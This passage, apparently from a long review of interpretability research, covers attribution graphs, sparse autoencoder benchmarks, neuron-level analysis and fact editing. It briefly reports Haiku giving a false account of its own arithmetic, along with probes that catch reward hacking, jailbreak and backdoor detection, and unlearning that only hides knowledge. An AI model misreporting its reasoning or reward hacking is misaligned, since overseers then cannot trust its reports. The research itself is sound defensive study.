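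A substitute whose output differs from the original model's half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which correct the transcoder's errors, and freeze attention, so that each head keeps its attention pattern from the original run. The adjusted version gives exactly the original output, but its construction guarantees this, so the match is no evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

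Freezing attention and the model's rescaling steps also makes the direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ simple to calculate. It is the strength of $s$ times a fixed weight, $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of these effects. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The invented numbers below show how a graph breaks down the input to a "say Austin" feature.

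| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature, directly | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

The "say Austin" feature gets half its input from "Texas". If the feature needs an input of at least 2.5 to become active, removing "Texas" switches it off. A tenth of the input comes from an error node and cannot be traced further, because error nodes have no inputs of their own and no interpretable meaning.

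### Making the graph readable

Around a hundred features are active for each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Researchers cut it down by ranking nodes according to their influence on the output along every path. The strength of a path is the product of the shares at each step. In the invented example, "Texas" provides half the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" provides 60 per cent of the input to "Texas", its influence through that path is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adding the direct share of 0.1 gives 0.4. With all the shares in a matrix $A$, the total over paths of every length is

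$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

At the default setting, pruning cuts nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, while the share of behaviour explained falls by about 20 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues published results for four settings on one prompt about an acronym. Their completeness score, which differs from Wang and colleagues' completeness test, measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

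| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are bigger than this one, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered for the answer, so the researchers grouped them. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping and found no method that was good enough.

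The diagrams in the researchers' papers show only selected groups of features and leave out necessary but dull ones, such as "this is a maths problem". The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain. The scores in the table therefore describe the pruned graph, and the simpler diagrams that most readers see explain less of the behaviour.

### Checking the graph against the model

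An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so researchers check it by changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step. But the graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route is not the only one.

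As a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influences in the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. They are less reliable across many layers, because the substitute model and the original respond similarly one layer after a change but differ considerably more in later layers.

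Some of these checks are easier to pass than they seem. With attention frozen, the method almost guarantees that suppressing one feature will weaken those it feeds directly. Effects on features further downstream and on the answer are the real test. Researchers often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, and they usually reported results from the layer where the effect was largest.

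Sometimes the model did not do what the graph implied. One graph suggested that Haiku declines to answer questions about people when its "unknown name" features are active. But activating those features did not make it decline to answer when asked which sport Michael Jordan played. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes such failures as uncommon in its case studies.

### Planning a rhyme

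One of those studies concerns a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could write this second line in two ways. It could improvise until the end of the line and then choose a word that fits the rhyme and the sense, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

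In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Lindsey et al. traced the graph back from "rabbit", the last word of a rhyming couplet. They expected features for sound and features for meaning to meet near the end of the second line. Instead, they found an important group of features active on the newline token, before that line had begun. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then fed into "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

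They then tested this hypothesis in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

They also applied the change at each token of the prompt in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". The change affected the final word only when applied at the newline. This is hard to explain if the added feature simply makes the model more likely to say "green" next, because then it should work best just before the final word.

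The planned word also shaped the rest of the line. A second graph, traced back from "like", showed that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped the model write "like a starving rabbit". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model's wording changed to lead towards "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" features at the newline made Haiku end its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. This shows how well researchers can control the ending, but not how often Haiku plans without this intervention. They found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned.

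In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same mechanism in four much smaller open models, using publicly available transcoders. He tried seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Each had a single position where adding features raised the probability of the new word, but it was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. The effect was strong enough to change the text in only two combinations.

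Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the newline. When he added a word's feature there and let the model write the whole line, the model began the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. He had searched for features that directly promote a rhyming word, so he could have missed features that hold a plan in some other form. His last experiment avoided this problem by using no features. He replaced everything the model had computed at the newline, at every layer, with the values from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

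Jacopin thinks this limits where the finding applies but does not refute it. He notes that Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges with scale. A mechanism found in Haiku may therefore be missing from a smaller model, so engineers have reason to repeat the test on their own models.

### Adding two numbers

Haiku also adds in an unfamiliar way. Given 36 + 59, it works along several paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer, using a feature that means roughly "the sum is near 92". Another finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The estimate and the last digit together give 95.

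When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for the same conversation contained the parallel paths already found in the shorter prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

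Changing the features supported most of this account. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku confidently answer 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

The graph also helped researchers recognise the same step elsewhere. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a list of academic references, just before Haiku gave the year for volume 36 of a journal. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 is from 1995. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Haiku gave 1998 instead. It would be hard to tell from the output alone that Haiku uses the same feature for sums and for citations.

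In this case, the circuit study did better than the simple baseline of asking the model, which gave a false answer. The finding has little immediate practical value, though, because Haiku answered every two-digit sum in the researchers' tests correctly, so there was no fault to fix. The case also shows how easily people mislabel features. Based on ordinary text samples, the researchers thought the 6-plus-9 feature represented any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake by checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Researchers can't check the label on a refusal feature this exhaustively, because nobody can list every possible harmful request.

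### What the analyst gets for her time

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. When the method works, a trained analyst can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Validation takes additional time. Anthropic estimates a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

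If every attempt takes two hours and one in four succeeds, each useful graph takes an average of eight hours, including failed attempts but not validation. Analysts may abandon hopeless graphs sooner, which would lower the average.

Researchers must also train the transcoder first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Researchers can then reuse the transcoder for every prompt they trace in the same model.

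None of these figures measures narrowing directly. Lindsey and colleagues did not record their hypotheses in advance or run a blind comparison, but they believe the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. The rhyme study supports this belief, since they began with the wrong hypothesis and the graph led them to a better one. They accept that simpler tools such as probes can often test a hypothesis once somebody has thought of it, but they think coming up with the hypothesis will often be harder.

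### Where tracing fails

An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt. That suits a question with a one-word answer, but when a model reasons over several paragraphs, often no single token is decisive. Graphs are also hard to compare across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active in all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split the idea into narrower features.

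Freezing attention leaves out another large part of the computation. A graph includes the information that attention heads carry from one token to another, but not why the heads attended to those tokens. When Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature marking the text after the letter B, and omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. When a model repeats a name from earlier in the text, the graph only links the two occurrences. Earlier methods could explain that kind of copying, so Ameisen and colleagues say the graphs could count as a step backwards in this respect.

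Unusual prompts are hard to analyse because the transcoder has not learned the features needed to represent them. In one case, a user asked for malware code with scrambled capitalisation and spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The tool may therefore be least helpful on the strange inputs that most worry investigators.

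Graphs normally show only active features, which makes it hard to explain why a model did *not* do something. Researchers can sometimes get round this by comparing two prompts. Haiku declines to name the sport of Michael Batkin, an invented person, but answers for Michael Jordan. The comparison showed that features for "can't answer" are on by default and that features for familiar names suppress them. This helped explain an error in which Haiku credited a well-known AI researcher with a paper he had not written. His name had weakly activated the features for known answers, and suppressing those features strongly enough made Haiku decline to name a paper. This finding comes closest of all these to what an engineer with a misbehaving model would want, but it depended on somebody thinking of a suitable pair of prompts.

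Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on nearly every prompt they studied. In the Michael Jordan prompt, one path promoted "basketball" specifically and another promoted sports in general. Parallel paths make a behaviour harder to fix, and self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for a change, makes the paths harder to separate. Ameisen and colleagues note that inactive features could switch on after a change and dampen its effect. Their experiments hold attention patterns fixed, so they would miss any self-repair in which heads start to attend to different tokens.

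All these difficulties grow with the length of the text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the team had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. An AI agent working on a software task can produce far more. If it wrote 20,000 tokens and each took an hour to trace, tracing them all would take about ten working years. An investigator would have to choose which tokens to trace, and to choose well they must already suspect where things went wrong. For long transcripts, a graph could help explain a suspicious moment that someone has found by other means, provided the method can handle the preceding text.

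### Sharing and automating the work

Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace circuits too. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025, *Circuit-Tracer*) released a software library for this and connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore model features. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations jointly replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

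Other projects aim to reduce the time analysts spend reading graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) starts from a graph for a prompt such as the one about Dallas, traced in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five new prompts with the same sentence pattern but different content. If a feature stays active when the city changes, for example, it probably does not stand for Dallas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also proposes using language models to annotate the graphs. Faster labelling would save analysts time, but it can't restore what the graph leaves out. The Gemma graphs also hold attention fixed.

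An AI agent that looks for circuits can be graded on whether it finds one that experts have already described, but it could score well by recalling the literature without having found anything in the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the indirect object identification circuit, lists particular heads and refers to the published work, which it wrongly attributes to Anthropic. An agent built on such a model could be tested on an unpublished circuit instead, though somebody would first have to trace that circuit reliably by other means.

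## Benchmarks of learned features against simpler methods

An attribution graph can be no better than the features in it. Researchers have tested sparse autoencoder features by checking them against known answers, running the same tools on untrained networks, and comparing the features with probes, which take little compute to train. Probes have usually performed better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect.

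### Are the features stable parts of a model?

A sparse autoencoder leaves something out of almost every activation it rebuilds. To see how much this matters, researchers put the rebuilt activation into the model in place of the original and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left the model predicting only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate relied on extrapolation, and newer autoencoders are more accurate. But a circuit made of features needs autoencoders at several layers, which can worsen predictions further.

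A common score makes the damage look small. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's prediction error with its own activations, $H^*$ is the error with rebuilt ones, and $H_0$ is the error when researchers set the activations to zero. If these errors were 2.0, 2.3 and 12 (invented numbers), the score would be 0.97. It looks nearly perfect mainly because setting activations to zero wrecks the model, so almost any replacement does far better. A rise from 2.0 to 2.3 can still be serious, since each further cut in a model's error takes much more training than the last.

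The pressure to use few features also distorts the features an autoencoder learns. The word "snake" starts with S, so an obvious dictionary would use two features for it: "starts with S", in direction (1, 0), and "snake", in direction (0, 1). At strength 1 each, they produce the activation (1, 1), with a total strength of 2. But a single "snake" feature in direction (0.71, 0.71) can produce the same activation at strength 1.41. Training favours the lower total, and the "starts with S" feature then stays off whenever the word is "snake".

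In absorption, a feature fails to activate on some of the inputs its label describes. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95 per cent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent. Absorption is more dangerous than the splitting of broad features into narrow ones, because an analyst can find the narrow features and group them, but she cannot tell from the label "starts with S" that the feature misses "snake". If the label were "request for malware", she would not know which requests the feature missed.

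Features can also depend on the seed, a setting that determines the random numbers each training run starts from. If a dictionary listed the model's own parts, runs with different seeds should produce much the same list. Barez and colleagues include instability across seeds among the known faults of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and dead ones that never become active. An engineer who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, because another run might have produced one.

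Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a bad result could reflect either a poor autoencoder or a wrong theory of features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoided this problem by testing autoencoders on artificial activations generated from chosen features, each of which was a direction, as the theory assumes. The autoencoders still made poor probes, and those that reconstructed activations more accurately did not necessarily find the true features. One design improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features. Since the features fit the theory, these results point to faults in the autoencoders themselves.

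### High scores on an untrained network

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one, and then they test the description. In one test, called fuzzing, they give a model passages with certain tokens marked, and it uses the description to judge which markings show where the feature was active. A high score means the description predicts the feature's activity well.

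Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this procedure on models with random weights, in which there was almost nothing to find. They made these models by copying Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and randomizing the weights. They trained autoencoders on the original models and the copies, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a large open model write and test descriptions of those features.

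The scores of the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped, while the smaller models showed a wider gap. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word got different noise each time. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test can give low scores when an autoencoder has no regular pattern to find.

A random network still contains regular patterns because, for example, it converts the word "however" to the same list of numbers every time. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that word, and a language model can describe the feature accurately, but the description doesn't show what a network learned in training.

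Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. Features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model computes with. Researchers can check by comparing the score with that of a copy of the same model with random weights.

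Descriptions can also fail to separate a feature that affects an answer from others that only look relevant. A May 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presents ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features looked related to blue. The researchers had to look more closely at what each one responded to and what it affected later in the model to tell them apart.

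### Detection contests with probes

There was good reason to expect learned features to help with detection. If a dictionary already contains the right concept, a classifier should need only a few labelled examples to find it, and should be less likely to rely on a coincidental pattern in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball.

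The researchers ran each text through a language model, mainly Gemma-2-9B, and took the activation at the last token. For the autoencoder method, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a simple classifier on those. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations. Each method's score was the probability that it would rank a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so a perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

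Kantamneni and colleagues chose between methods as a practitioner would. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on one batch of examples and then measured it on a fresh batch. This guards against lucky results, which a researcher would probably get by trying many autoencoders and reporting the best. They ran the procedure once with only the baselines available and once with the autoencoder probes added. The difference between the two results shows how much the autoencoder probes help someone who already has the baselines.

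With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probes were the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the methods available slightly lowered the average score. That can happen when a method does well by chance on the data used to choose between methods and gets picked over a better one.

The researchers had expected the autoencoders to do better in harder conditions, and tried four:

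- They cut the number of training examples to as few as two.
- They made one answer much rarer than the other, down to 5 per cent of examples.
- They flipped up to half the training labels.
- On eight datasets, they changed the test examples, for instance by translating them or using cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

The autoencoder probes brought no average improvement in the first three conditions. In the fourth they often coped worse than a plain probe.

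One of the translated datasets shows why. The task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room", and the dictionary had a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". That feature scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. Someone who relied on the description would have predicted the wrong behaviour in every language where the feature was weak or inactive. Pruning features that looked irrelevant improved the results slightly on two datasets, but by much less than changing the test examples had lowered them.

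An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own autoencoder probes used only the last token and beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Anthropic's probes had used each feature's strongest value anywhere in the text. When they tried this on 60 datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6 per cent, but the baselines were still limited to the last token. The win rate fell to 8.7 per cent once they added a baseline that could also use the whole text. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared after a serious search for a strong baseline.

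In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers to do this, then tested them on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. They had hoped that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would pick up fewer accidental patterns and so cope better with new attacks. But ordinary probes performed almost perfectly, and classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse. The result contributed to the team's decision to put less effort into basic research on autoencoders.

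These comparisons tested particular autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues say that probing performance is only a proxy for usefulness. Still, the comparisons tested the method many times under a wide range of conditions. Supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, also did better in AxBench, a benchmark of both steering and detection.

### Do the standard scores predict usefulness?

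For years, researchers mostly judged a new autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt activations with a given number of features. But an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each one its own entry, without explaining anything.

SAEBench replaced the single measure with eight, including automatic interpretability scores, absorption and the removal of hazardous knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and found that improvements on the usual scores did not reliably lead to better results on practical tests. The Matryoshka design, which trains a nested series of dictionaries together, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the other designs but did best on five of the eight measures, mostly those that test whether features match single concepts and separate different ones. Simpler baselines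 still beat the autoencoders on several of the tasks.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests now in SAEBench. He ran each five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the test's random seed. He also checked whether scores rose as an autoencoder trained and, for the tests that allowed it, whether they matched the truth on artificial data with 16,384 known features.

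Two tests proved to be very poor measures of autoencoder quality. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a dataset in which all the doctors are men. They then switch off the features most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias goes away. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they switch off the features for one category, such as a profession, and check whether only the classifier for that category gets worse. With 500 features switched off, scores on both tests fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin recommends against using either test.

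The repeated runs show how far apart two autoencoders must be before a single comparison means anything.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 500 features switched off | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last test, one autoencoder would have to score nearly twice as high as the other. Automatic interpretability scores look much steadier, but Heap and colleagues showed that a steady score can fail to measure what a model has learned.

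Chanin then compared four close variants of the Matryoshka design, training each from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures showed clear differences between the variants. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. If a researcher trained each variant once and published the best result, its advantage could be due to chance.

This audit weakens part of the 2025 evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders, since SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which they did best. It gives much less reason to doubt the verdict on probes, because the most reliable test Chanin found was adapted from the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Kantamneni's group had also compared successive autoencoder designs and found only a slight improvement in probing, too small to rule out chance.

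### Why a labelled probe wins, and what a dictionary can add

Researchers train a probe to detect one concept, and it can use any direction in the activations. They train an autoencoder to reconstruct the whole activation from a few features, without specifying which concepts they will need later. The autoencoder in the earlier worked example reconstructed the activation (3, 4, 0.1) as (3, 4, 0). If the third number marked a harmful request, a probe trained on the activations could detect it, but a classifier trained on the autoencoder's features could not, however many labelled examples it had, because the autoencoder had dropped that number.

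People who know what they are looking for have good reason to train a probe. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, trained probes to catch reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a high score in training. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that these probes can detect reward hacking efficiently while a model runs.

The main argument for dictionaries is that they can show people concepts nobody thought to label. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a 2024 commentary on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet, argues that researchers need to train the dictionary only once per model. They can then easily search it for anything, and may find something they did not expect.

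By June 2026 Anthropic was using dictionaries in roughly this way. Der, Kamath and Thompson explain in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model has behaved worryingly and look at which features were active. Some of these features may describe a broader tendency, such as distress or a suspicion of being tested, and researchers can then use them as probes on other transcripts. Turn-averaged autoencoders are meant to reduce the number of features they have to read. The dictionary gives researchers more hypotheses to investigate, a benefit that benchmarks with a known target do not measure.

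Kantamneni and colleagues found two such surprises. The first was in a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, where one feature repeatedly failed to match the labels. The researchers read the sentences and found that the feature was often right. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label in a quarter of cases. The second surprise was in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature that separated the two fairly well responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

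The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on each dataset, looked at what it responded to, and found the same wrong labels and the same reliance on punctuation. The feature was still more accurate on the wrongly labelled sentences than the probe, which had learned from the faulty labels. A dictionary can also separate several reasons why two groups of texts differ, while one probe combines them in a single direction.

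Poor feature descriptions limit what people can find by searching. One feature picked out Italian subjects with a score of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An analyst searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it. Both of these surprises also started from labelled data, which an investigator facing an unknown fault does not have. Blind audits are closer to that situation.

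### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that this was largely a mistake. He re-examines the evidence that first persuaded the field, some of which he helped find. He and a colleague had described a car feature in InceptionV1 that spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

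He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training images the same. He had found almost no neurons he could interpret in the last layer of the original, but 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together, as they should have if superposition were the explanation.

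His evidence from language models is more preliminary. He treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks many apparent mixtures of functions come from growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

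Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations an analyst counts and what the analyst regards as a single job. This is a serious limitation, because an analyst who defines "related" loosely could find a single job for almost any neuron. Predicting a neuron's activity is a stricter test.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tried this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) on another Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts". They first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers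 could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last of these results is impressive, because it is hard to write such text from a description that is only roughly right. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive, because it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. Telling it from a passage about Utah would be a better test. Another check, modelled on Heap and colleagues' experiment, would be to describe and score neurons in a copy of the model with random weights.

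The neurons that matter may also be too many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. At one description a second, reading the descriptions of 286,000 neurons would take 79 hours for a single token. An investigator would therefore still need a way to pick out the few neurons that bear on her question. inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert counted, the model needed about 12 per cent of its neurons, rather than the 7.8 per cent Goodfire reported.

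*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, studied neurons through their effect on the model's output. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to read which words that addition made more likely. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it added "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

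Researchers found that facts are spread over many neurons, and that many of these usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. But the neurons involved mostly stand for related concepts. A person may therefore be able to read how a model recalls a fact but have no simple way to remove it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on practical tasks. They or an AI agent chose the neurons by reading each neuron's description, the passages that activated it most and the words it made more likely. This required no labelled examples or further training.

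| Job | How neurons compared |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than searching for keywords or similar passages; usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering behaviour | About as good as trained methods |
| Finding hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models | Helped an auditor |

The detection result agrees with the earlier comparisons, since methods that used labels again did better where labels were available. It also sets a new baseline for sparse autoencoders, which must now outperform the model's own neurons when no labels exist, because those neurons need no extra training. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the site added 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026, which makes that comparison easier.

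Neurons also have an advantage in audits of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its place in the network, so researchers can compare each neuron directly with its counterpart in the original model. With two separately trained dictionaries, they would first have to match the features. Comparing neurons helped Shone and Dunlap use the weights to find faults that other researchers had deliberately planted in models. Some of the models had backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), and others had learned to misbehave broadly from narrow training.

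They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. The methods whose effects carried over to new questions resembled a backdoor that lowered the model's accuracy when the subject came up. A developer who looked only at the model's wrong answers could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

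## Experiments in changing behaviour through internals

If developers know where a model stores a fact, or which feature causes an unwanted behaviour, they should find it easier to change only that fact or behaviour. Researchers have tested this idea by editing weights and by altering activations while a model runs. A change in behaviour shows that the intervention works. Researchers need further experiments to show that it works for the reason they give, and a direct comparison to show that it works better than a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning.

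### Rewriting a fact where the model stores it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, can reproduce. They located each fact with causal tracing. For example, given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original internal values at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability comes back. By this test, the fact is stored in the layers where restoring the values recovers the most probability.

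Next they edited the facts with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME's developers had used causal tracing to choose which block to edit. If tracing were a good guide, edits should have worked best in the layers where it located the fact. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

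These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they got the same result with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing did help predict success on that task, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose one. This suggests that ROME worked, but not for the reason its developers gave for choosing the layer.

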